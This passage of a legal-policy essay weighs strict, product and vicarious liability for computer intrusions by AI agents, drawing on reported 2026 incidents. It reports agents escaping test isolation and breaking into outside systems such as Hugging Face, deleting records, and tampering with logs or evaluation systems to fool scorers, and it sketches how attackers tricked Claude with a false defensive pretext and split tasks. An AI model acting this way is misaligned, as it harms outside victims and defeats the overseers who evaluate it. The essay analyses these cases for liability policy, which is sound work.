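Under the Third Restatement, unpredictability could also hurt the victim's case, because the risk has to be foreseeable. A court would probably distinguish the general danger from the exact way it came about. OpenAI didn't know which flaw its agents would exploit, but the possibility of an escape was already known. Two years earlier, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had described a hypothetical computer worm, written by a model during a provider's tests, that escapes and spreads around the world. The paper said frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, since few companies develop it and its risks may be unusually large, but warned that courts are generally quite hesitant to add to the list of such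 activities.

### Most intrusions cause no physical harm

Porcaro concedes that his argument isn't a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of injury and property damage. Most intrusions cause neither. Under the Third Restatement, the activity must threaten physical harm, and the victim can recover only for physical harm. Even if a court accepts that a provider's agents could shut down a hospital's equipment and injure patients, a company whose customer records the agents copy has suffered no physical harm.

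The known losses from 2026 mostly fail this test. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it did not report any broken hardware. The records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted come a little closer to meeting the test, but the Third Restatement covers damage to tangible property, and a court would have to decide whether a few database rows count as tangible property.

The Second Restatement's wording may help plaintiffs slightly more, since a computer is movable property and an intruder can stop it from working. But it also limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court classified hacking tests as abnormally dangerous because a model might disable a hospital, a company that lost only its passwords would not be covered.

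Porcaro thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack also threatens physical harm. *Spano* gives him some support, because New York's court abandoned a distinction that had stood for more than 70 years. But the Brooklyn garage was physically wrecked, and the court changed only the rule about how a blast could cause damage, not what counted as damage. Extending strict liability to confidential data would be a bigger step, and it would conflict with courts' general reluctance to compensate pure economic loss.

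Without that step, the deterrent would be weak. If the victims in the earlier worked example lost only data and staff time, the careful provider would owe none of the remaining $0.8 million and would keep its agents online, just as it would under negligence. It would owe damages only for the rare intrusion that hurts someone or destroys equipment.

### Whether careful testing is still dangerous

The risk must also remain despite reasonable care. Porcaro calls the OpenAI case a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, but he describes it as a test with few safeguards. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, three reported in July and one added in September. If better precautions would have prevented the harm, a court could limit the victims to a negligence claim.

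Many earlier claims failed because reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's operator sued the company that shipped it. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, found that carelessness had caused the leak, not the chemical's own properties. Careful handling could prevent such leaks, so he saw no need for strict liability.

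Victims of hacking tests can best reply that even good isolation can fail. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Porcaro also cites a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible task. Unlike stored chemicals, an AI model can search for weaknesses in its containment, so isolation that holds one model may not hold a later one that is better at finding unknown flaws.

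The strength of this argument depends on how much isolation is practical. Careful testing may carry little risk if providers can run useful tests on machines with no outside network connection. But if the tests need some connection, perhaps to download software, some risk will remain however careful the provider is. The 2026 incidents don't settle whether careful testing would still be dangerous, because in most of them the provider or its contractor had also made an avoidable mistake.

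A provider might also argue that intrusions are too rare to create a highly significant risk, since Anthropic's July review found three in about 141,000 runs. But a court would consider the whole testing programme, just as it wouldn't judge blasting by the danger of a single stick of dynamite. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, an unlikely harm can also create a highly significant risk if it would be enormous. Losses so far have been modest, so victims would have to rely on evidence of what these models could do to a more sensitive target.

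### What counts as common usage

Language models are in everyday use, so a victim would have to define the dangerous activity more narrowly. The provider would say that, like several competitors, it offers a general-purpose AI system to millions of ordinary customers. The victim would say that the provider switched off an unreleased model's safeguards and told it to hack, which very few organisations do.

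The Restatements' commentary has examples that support each side. Explosives are not in common usage because few people handle them, even though many construction projects need them. Electricity and gas service is in common usage, even where a single company provides it, because the wires and pipes reach most buildings. Hacking tests are more like explosives, since the public benefits from them only indirectly, while a released assistant that people use at home and at work is more like electricity.

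The Third Restatement rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage, however dangerous it is. For released models, this obstacle is likely to grow. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers learn to build them, inside and outside the United States. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If using such models becomes common, providers could escape strict liability just as intrusions increase.

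Shavell considers the restriction a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity and so leads to more accidents. His case is strong on deterrence grounds, since an intrusion harms its victim no less when many other companies run similar agents. But Shavell and Henson are arguing for a change in the law, and a court that follows the Third Restatement would have to apply the restriction as it stands.

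Judges may also treat a well-known danger as a normal part of life. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), another case in Open Casebook, a neighbour's ram attacked an 82-year-old man in Washington State, breaking five of his ribs, his sternum and his shoulder. He sued without accusing his neighbour of carelessness, and an appeals court refused to make owners of rams strictly liable. Farmers have always kept male animals for breeding, and the animals' dangerous temper is part of what makes them useful. The law instead expects their owners to take more care than owners of gentler animals.

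A provider could make the same argument about a model's hacking skills, which are hard to separate from its ability to write and repair software. For a general-purpose model, the ram seems a better comparison than Weil's tiger. But owners are strictly liable for an animal they know to be unusually dangerous for its kind. A provider that kept running a model after learning that it had repeatedly broken into outside systems would look more like the owner of a dog with a history of biting. Such an owner's strict liability does not depend on whether the activity is in common usage, but it still covers only physical harm.

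### Why misuse is the hardest case

Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity falls on whoever carries it out, which in the testing case is plainly the provider. The activity is also uncommon, and nobody has misused the model. The provider's main defences would be that the harm was not physical and that better isolation would have prevented it.

Once a provider has released a model, it looks more like a seller. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, in which the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than the result of improper use. The Third Restatement's commentary likewise attributes the danger of guns to their misuse, not their sale.

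The same reasoning would protect a provider whose customer uses a model to hack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the attackers chose the targets and wanted the harm. The Third Restatement's wording is also a problem for the victims, because it requires that the risk remain when *all* actors take reasonable care. People who deliberately break into computers are not taking reasonable care, so the risk they create does not count toward this requirement.

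A gun maker hands over the weapon, whereas the provider of a hosted AI model keeps the model on its own computers and runs it each time the attacker sends a command. A court could therefore decide that the provider is taking part in the activity, as Porcaro's plan for joint liability assumes. This would answer the objection that the product has left the provider's control, but it would not make the attacker's purpose part of the inherent danger of running a language model. The argument does not apply to open-weight models, because their providers, like gun makers, have given up control.

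Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical to show what strict liability for all misuse would mean. A model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns how to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. The lessons helped cause the theft, so the provider would have to pay, even though it had only offered a good programming course. He thinks virtually every court would reject this result, and that seems right.

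Customer tasks fall between testing and misuse. If an agent breaks into a gym's booking system on its own initiative, the customer hasn't misused it, and the danger seems to come from the agent. But a court might say that the customer, not the provider, was carrying on the activity, and running errands with an AI assistant is quickly becoming common. The harm is also unlikely to be physical. A victim would have a better case than after a deliberate attack, but would probably still lose.

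### Strict liability only for dangerous capabilities

A narrower rule would make providers strictly liable only for harm from capabilities that are themselves abnormally dangerous. This would protect the provider of the programming course. As Ramakrishnan explains the idea, designing new pathogens without human help would count as such a capability, but sending emails very efficiently would not, even though it helps people who spread malicious software.

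Hacking skills are harder to classify. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or causing billions of dollars of damage. He then asks how a court should treat a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or one that can find them only in simple code. Attackers must find flaws to exploit them, but programmers look for the same flaws to fix them. Ramakrishnan thinks these abilities differ only in how much risk they pose, with no conceptual boundary between them. To draw a line, a court would have to judge how much risk is acceptable and what might justify it. He thinks courts can make those judgments more openly under negligence law.

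Ramakrishnan is right that the risk increases gradually, but the law often sets fixed limits on risks that vary by degree. Driving just above a speed limit is barely more dangerous than driving just below it, yet drivers benefit from knowing the limit in advance. He accepts that legislatures are free to impose strict liability for particular AI capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of capabilities like the autonomous attack in his example.

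A legislature could go further and define the dangerous capability with a test. For example, it might impose strict liability for intrusions by any model that can break into a standard practice network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Independent evaluators would run the test. A model that could find flaws but not carry out an attack would not meet this threshold, but its provider would still be liable for negligence. With such a test, courts would not have to decide in every lawsuit whether a model was abnormally dangerous.

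The result would depend heavily on how evaluators ran the test. Ramakrishnan points out that a little extra training or better supporting software can greatly improve a model's performance, and that people may discover the most effective methods only after the model's release. A model that tested below the threshold could be well above it three months later. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the test and find some way to detect models that providers had trained to do badly on it.

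A fixed threshold would also create a sudden jump in liability. In the worked example, a careful provider would owe none of the remaining $0.8 million if its model succeeded in 49% of attempts, but all of it at 51%. It might spend up to $0.8 million a year to get below the threshold, even if the changes barely reduced the number of intrusions. The legislature would have to revise the threshold as models improved. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can carry out serious attacks, releasing another one may do more good than harm because it helps defenders.

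The legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by defining an activity instead of a capability. It could make any company strictly liable for intrusions that happen while it runs a model on hacking tasks with the usual safeguards switched off. The company would know when it was doing this, so nobody would have to measure the model's capabilities first. The statute could expressly cover stolen data and clean-up costs, and it could apply even if such tests became common. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could base legislation on the ultrahazardous doctrine, and this would be a relatively simple way to do so.

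Such a statute would probably have covered the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from their own tests. It should not end useful testing, since the charge for the three intrusions in Anthropic's July review was estimated earlier at only about $4 a run. But it would not help someone hacked by a customer's agent or by a criminal using a released model.

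## Product liability and liability for an AI agent as for an employee

Two other branches of American law can make a company pay without proof that it was careless. Product liability would treat a model that breaks into a computer as a defective product, and vicarious liability would treat it as an employee whose misconduct is the company's responsibility. Both suit everyday AI assistants better than a doctrine about explosives does, because neither requires the activity to be unusual. A provider therefore couldn't escape liability by pointing out that millions of people use its models.

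### Whether a model is a product

Product liability developed around physical goods, and American courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California accepted that certain features of social media platforms could be products, while a state judge there ruled that the platforms themselves were not.

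*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major American injury case about a chatbot built on a large language model. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The federal trial court let her product liability claims go ahead. It treated the app as a product for her complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. Breaking into a computer doesn't express an idea, so this limit shouldn't be an obstacle for the victim of an intrusion.

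Ramakrishnan thinks such decisions may signal a general shift in the law. But *Garcia* is a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and other courts can disagree with it. A hacking victim would also have to persuade a judge to extend the ruling from a chatbot's conversations to an agent's actions.

### Whose expectations count

If a court accepts that a model is a product, the victim must still show that its design was defective. American courts mainly use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

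The victim of an intrusion is usually not the provider's customer but may still have a claim, since California's supreme court allowed bystanders to rely on product liability in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The consumer-expectations test is awkward to apply to bystanders, however, because they have no particular expectations about a product somebody else bought. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertilizer that the bombers had allegedly turned into an explosive. They lost in a federal appeals court because they couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

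A provider could use the same defence in the misuse case. Programmers expect a coding model to be good at finding flaws in software, so a model that finds them for a criminal is no more dangerous than its ordinary customers expect. The customer-task case is easier for the victim, because someone who asks an assistant to book a gym class doesn't expect it to break into the booking system.

Ramakrishnan worries that focusing on customers would also distort how courts judge safeguards. An agent that gives up whenever a website refuses it access is less useful to customers, but the website's owner would much rather it gave up. Providers already have commercial reasons to side with their customers, so a rule meant to protect outsiders shouldn't start from what customers want.

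The risk-utility test can take outsiders' losses into account. California's version helps victims considerably, because they only have to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The provider then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, the victim has to identify a safer alternative design. That might be easy in the gym case, where the assistant could have asked for confirmation before cancelling anything, but it would be much harder if an agent had invented a new way to break in.

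The difference could change the outcome of the earlier example, in which a careful provider's agents earn $0.5 million a year but cause $0.8 million of harm. In California, the provider might be unable to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In a state that requires a safer alternative, the victims might recover nothing, because the provider has already bought the safeguard worth buying.

Ramakrishnan also argues that a provider's mistake may have little to do with design. Engineers specify how a car's brakes will work, but they train a model and find out afterwards how it behaves. The provider may have tested the model too little, or its staff may have ignored signs that a customer was attacking a bank. Jurors could find a question about "an alternative design" confusing in such a case, whereas under a negligence instruction they would directly consider what a careful company would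 have done.

Victims in many states can bring both claims, but losing one can defeat the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find both that a car's design was sound and that the company had designed it negligently.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) is more optimistic about fitting AI into existing product law. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, because a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a badly welded joint, however good its quality control was. A victim who could trace an intrusion to the training data wouldn't have to propose a safer design. But tracing it would be difficult, and someone would still have to define what adequate data would have been, whereas a welded joint can be checked against the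 manufacturer's own drawings.

### Models that nobody has bought

Product liability applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, so it does not cover most of the testing case. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them for its own purposes and had not supplied them to anyone. Product liability would therefore not apply even if a court considered the agents defective.

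The same gap extends to some models outside the provider's premises. Ramakrishnan argues that a provider that gives a trusted organisation a model to test has not distributed it commercially. On that view, product liability wouldn't cover the intrusion during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, or an attack by someone who stole a poorly guarded model. It might cover open-weight models, depending on why they were released. A company that gives a model away to gain a commercial advantage has arguably distributed a product, but a company with no commercial motive almost certainly hasn't.

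In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's supreme court extended product liability from companies that sell goods to companies that lease them. But a leasing company still supplies a product to someone for money, so applying the doctrine to a model that never left its maker would be a much bigger change. Applying it to non-commercial releases could also have unwelcome effects. Product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a downloaded model might have to pay for the model's flaws.

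Product liability has a serious weakness as a deterrent because it does not apply where the provider has the most control over the risk, which is also where most of the known intrusions of 2026 happened.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, tried to settle some of these questions with the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). The bill would make AI systems products under federal law. It counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so a victim wouldn't need to show a physical injury or a damaged machine. It also defines a product's design to include training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection about design.

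Under the bill, a victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a false promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken "all possible care". This liability would cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Because criminals are known to hack with AI models, a provider would find it harder to rely on the reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb*.

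It is less clear how strict the rule would be in practice. Victims who allege careless design would usually have to identify a safer alternative, but the bill doesn't specify whether victims who bring a strict liability claim would have to do so too. If courts required this, the strict liability claim would add little to the one based on carelessness.

The bill would do less for a company in Hugging Face's position. The strict liability claim requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", which excludes models that the provider was only testing. The section on who may sue lists the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill defines a "person" to include corporations and mentions harm to businesses elsewhere. But as written, the bill would give a hacked company no clear right to sue.

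Providers of open-weight models would be liable too, except for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" that they had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. People often strip the safeguards from open models, so a provider would struggle to claim it hadn't anticipated this. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could sue the deployer instead. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

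According to the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would give victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections. The act would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm, so it could in principle cover intrusions from 2026.

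But the bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "introduced" in late August 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hawley has since proposed a different rule for hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he still describes agents as products, but that his new bill would make companies liable for *reckless* design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so on this point victims would have to prove more than they do under ordinary negligence law. At the hearing Roll Call covered, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

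Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley introduced the new bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. More bills are likely, since Democrats began preparing legislation on company liability after winning both chambers of Congress in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

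### Why Europe's new rules leave out hacked companies

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats software as a product. It expressly covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

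A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person may rightly expect or that the law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that Europe's 1985 test was arguably already about legitimate safety expectations in general, not just those of consumers. An outsider could therefore argue that he was entitled to expect that a stranger's AI agent would not delete his files, whatever the agent's owner expected.

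The revised directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely. When a defective product and a third party both contribute to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. This rule could help victims when a criminal misuses a model, though they would first have to establish that the model was defective and not merely useful to the criminal.

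But only natural persons can claim compensation, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face couldn't recover its losses under the directive. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A family could claim for any financial loss if an agent wiped its photographs, but would have to rely on data-protection law if the agent only copied them, because the directive doesn't treat a leak as a loss of data.

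Product liability also may not cover harm a model causes during testing. A manufacturer isn't liable if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and courts would have to decide whether an internal test counts as putting a model into service.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped companies as well as individuals. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but they would have gained access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement. A hacked company in the EU therefore depends mainly on its member state's ordinary liability law, which usually requires proof of fault.

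### When a break-in is part of the job

Vicarious liability applies more easily than product liability when the victim is a company or the model is not for sale. If courts treated AI agents as employees, a provider would be strictly liable for its agents' misconduct, but not for every accident they contributed to.

The main limit is that an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs only if they commit them within the "scope of employment". The Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on acting for others, excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but, while browsing, gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. The fraud has nothing to do with the agent's task, so a court would have to stretch the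 doctrine to make anyone vicariously liable for it.

A break-in that helps the agent finish its task is different, because it serves the employer's purpose by improper means. Employers have long had to pay for harm their employees cause in this way, even when they had forbidden the conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus, although his employer had told its drivers not to. The employer still had to pay for the damage because the driver was acting in the course of its business. An agent that breaks into a gym's computer to get its user a place in a class is in much the same position as the driver.

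The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. Some of OpenAI's agents had noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but under *Limpus* that wouldn't excuse OpenAI as their employer. OpenAI might argue that the agents defeated the purpose of its test by trying to cheat. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI had told the agents to obtain the flag, and that they were trying to do what OpenAI would count as success. Hugging Face seems to have the better argument, because an employee who cheats to meet a target is still trying to meet it.

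A court would also have to accept that software can commit something like a legal wrong. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty with deliberate acts, because he thinks an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has the relevant kind of intention, whether or not it is conscious. He finds carelessness much harder to apply, since a model may produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could call careless, and there is often no human or machine performance to compare it with. This problem is less serious for intrusions than for mistaken medical advice, because an agent that breaks into a computer usually does so on purpose.

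Treating an agent's acts as intentional wrongs could also help victims recover purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan points out that a company generally has no duty to take care to avoid causing a stranger such losses, but that a person who commits fraud must pay for them. Holding the provider liable for its model's "fraud" would close that gap, and he considers this an advantage over existing negligence law.

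In some of Anthropic's incidents, the model's state of mind would matter a great deal. If a human security tester had good grounds to believe he was working in a simulation, he might have done nothing wrong, and his employer would then have no misconduct to answer for. Anthropic's original view that the models believed what they were told would support that defence, but its later finding of recklessness would undermine it.

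Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd for liability to depend on such questions. He compares two models that wrongly tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. One made up the answer, while the other found it in a database its provider had supplied. To decide whether the second model was careless, a court would have to ask whether it should have trusted its provider. Here, as in the simulation case, the provider gave the model false information, and a sensible rule would make liability depend on whether the provider should have known better.

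### A bill and a proposal based on the employee analogy

A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would write a version of vicarious liability into statute. It would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a mentally sound adult had done it. The bill excludes defamation.

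The bill avoids arguments about whether software can have a mind. If a person who acted the same way would have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the AI system had it too, unless the developer shows otherwise. It doesn't matter how closely the act was related to the system's task, so there is no scope-of-employment test.

The strict rule doesn't apply if the user, or an intermediary that modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, quoted Senator Victoria Gu as saying that an earlier version of the bill focused on accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended. The 2026 bill fits the customer-task case well. In the worked example, even a careful provider would owe the remaining $0.8 million if the agents' customers were not at fault and the agents' conduct would have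 been wrongful had a person done it.

The bill fits the testing case badly. A provider that tests its own model is also the user, so the strict rule, read literally, wouldn't apply if the provider's own negligence had led to the intrusion. The victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the bill might defeat that too, because it gives the developer an "absolute defense", even under existing law, if the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same work. A provider that carelessly left a test connected to the internet could argue that its model had behaved as well as any human tester who believed the network was simulated.

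The 2026 bill's defences apply to all liability, so it could leave some victims worse off than they are now. The version that the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025) considered a year earlier didn't create this risk, because its defences applied only to strict liability.

The bill's opponents were more concerned about open models. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology industry group TechNet, warned that a developer could become strictly liable for injuries caused by someone else's use or modification of a model it had released for free. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) also objected that the original developer has little or no control over how others use its model. The exception for users and intermediaries at fault addresses part of this objection. But if everyone downstream was careful and the model still broke into a computer system, the original developer would be liable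 even though it had no way to intervene.

Gilrein also objected that the presumption about mental states treats AI systems as human. This objection seems less persuasive, because the presumption lets a court apply rules written for people to the same conduct by a machine without anyone having to believe that the machine thinks like a person.

The bill has not become law. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records that a House committee held it for further study on March 26, 2026. In July, Castro (2026) listed it among the session's failures in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*.

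*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong responding to the Hugging Face attack, goes further. It proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers, Google, not Kimi's developer, would be liable. If the law required intent, the court would look for it in the AI's behaviour.

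These rules would often make different people pay for the same intrusion.

| Case | Ordinary vicarious liability, if courts applied it to AI | Rhode Island bill | No-fault proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The provider, if the model's conduct would be wrongful in an employee | The provider, unless its own negligence as the user caused the intrusion | The provider |
| Customer task | The provider or the customer, depending on whom the court treats as the employer | The provider, unless the customer or an intermediary was at fault | Whoever runs the model, usually the provider |
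| Misuse | The attacker, and perhaps the provider if the model should have refused | The attacker, under existing law | The attacker, and the provider if the model could have recognised the crime |
| Open-weight | Whoever is using the model | The developer that trained or fine-tuned it, unless a user or intermediary was at fault | Whoever runs the model |

The no-fault proposal would give companies a reason to be careful about which open models they run. Some commenters feared that the proposal would encourage providers to publish their riskiest models and let others bear the liability. The author replied that many businesses would rather pay for Claude and leave the risk with Anthropic than run an open model and bear it themselves. That is plausible for large, cautious businesses, but less so for a small company with few assets, which has little to lose from a lawsuit.

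The proposal would also apply to criminal law, using the rules that sometimes make a company responsible for an employee's crime. The employee analogy supports less criminal liability than the author claims. One commenter pointed out that state law usually doesn't make a company criminally liable for a single offence by an ordinary employee, and that federal guidelines generally discourage such prosecutions. If a human employee had done what OpenAI's agents did, the company would probably not have faced charges.

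But the employee might have gone to prison, and would have lost access to OpenAI's computers. As a similar consequence for AI, another commenter suggested banning the offending model and closely related models until the provider had made them safer. This would frighten providers more than most fines, but it would also punish uninvolved businesses that had built products on the model. For most intrusions, civil liability would be a simpler deterrent. It would also compensate the victim, and a court wouldn't have to find the intent that hacking crimes usually require.

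### Gaps after release and skewed choices between safeguards

Ordinary vicarious liability no longer applies once a model leaves its provider's control. Ramakrishnan compares an open-weight model to a young man who gets job training from a charity and later commits a wrong while working for someone else. He isn't working for the charity, and a model that runs on a stranger's computer likewise isn't acting on its provider's behalf, even if the provider released it without taking any care to make it safe. The victim would need to show negligence to recover anything from the provider.

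Vicarious liability can also fail to cover the provider's own mistakes when the model is still on the provider's computers. Suppose a user gets a model to help with a crime by telling it a convincing lie. If a reasonable person would have believed the lie, the model has done nothing wrong, and the provider isn't vicariously liable. Yet the provider might have had other ways to detect the user's real purpose and failed to use them. This resembles the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers told Claude it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A sensible employee might not have noticed anything wrong with any single request, but the provider could look at the pattern across requests.

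Ramakrishnan doesn't think these gaps rule out vicarious liability, since courts could apply it alongside negligence. But he argues that even then it could push providers towards the wrong safeguards. Suppose a provider wants to stop criminals from using its model's hacking skills. It could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could verify customers' identities and give approved customers a version that refuses much less. Even if identity checks would prevent more harm, vicarious liability would give the provider a reason to choose refusals, because it would be liable for how the model behaved, not for how well the whole system worked.

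This distortion would be harmful in the case of hacking. Refusals also block defenders, as Hugging Face found during its investigation, whereas identity checks could give defenders access while keeping most attackers out.

Courts could reduce the problem by considering the safeguards around the model when they judge its conduct. A locksmith isn't careless if he opens a door for someone whose identity and address his employer has already checked, even if the customer turns out to be a burglar. If courts treated a model the same way, good identity checks would give its provider some protection from liability. But courts would have to decide whether the checks were good enough for the model to rely on, which is very close to asking whether the provider had been negligent.

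## Tracing an intrusion to a provider and dividing the responsibility

Even under strict liability, a victim would have to notice the intrusion, trace it to a provider and prove that the provider caused the loss. If several companies or people contributed, a court would also have to decide how much each owes.

### How long the 2026 intrusions went unnoticed

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and by July 16 the company had detected it, removed the intruder and published an account. Its monitoring system uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise.

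OpenAI took longer to realise that the intrusion came from its own AI. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. The company says it discovered the connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Other intrusions stayed hidden for months. The earliest of the three that Anthropic reported in July happened in April, and the company found them on July 24. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. It found the fourth intrusion, from January, only in August. Google's models broke into three companies in May, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular did not notify the affected AI companies until late July. Other kinds of harm can take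 as long to emerge. On July 18, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered in October.

These delays probably understate the problem, because they come from cases that somebody eventually found. Claude got into its targets through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. Companies with such weak defences are probably less likely than Hugging Face to notice an intrusion.

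### What a provider's records can show

A victim can detect an intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell which model had driven the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified it by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

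A provider that hosts a model can search transcripts of the model's work. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own models. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. A provider could use a similar search to check whether its model had ever contacted a particular victim's server.

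Such records may not be enough to trace an intrusion. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth intrusion. METR found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer, so records that an agent can edit are weak evidence. A provider may also delete session records after a while to protect its customers' privacy, so a victim who discovers a break-in seven months later might have no records left to request.

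In the misuse case, investigators may learn that an attacker used AI without learning which provider's model it was. In May 2026, Google announced that it had disrupted a criminal group's plan to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’* that Google found evidence that a language model had helped discover the flaw, but disclosed only that the model was probably neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A court can order a provider to hand over its logs, but the victim first needs a reason to suspect that provider rather than a competitor.

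With an open-weight model, the provider has no log to hand over, because the model runs on somebody else's machine. Police might identify the model if they seized the attacker's computer, but they would first have to catch the attacker.

### How untraced intrusions weaken deterrence

In the earlier example, a $1 million safeguard prevents $1.2 million of harm a year, so a provider that pays for all the harm buys it. If victims trace only one intrusion in four, and courts don't raise damages to make up for the missing claims, the safeguard saves the provider only $0.3 million, so the provider doesn't buy it.

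Poor tracing also weakens negligence liability as a deterrent. A provider without the safeguard causes $2 million of harm but expects to pay only a quarter of that, or $500,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

| Provider's expected yearly cost of the safeguard and damages (hypothetical) | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
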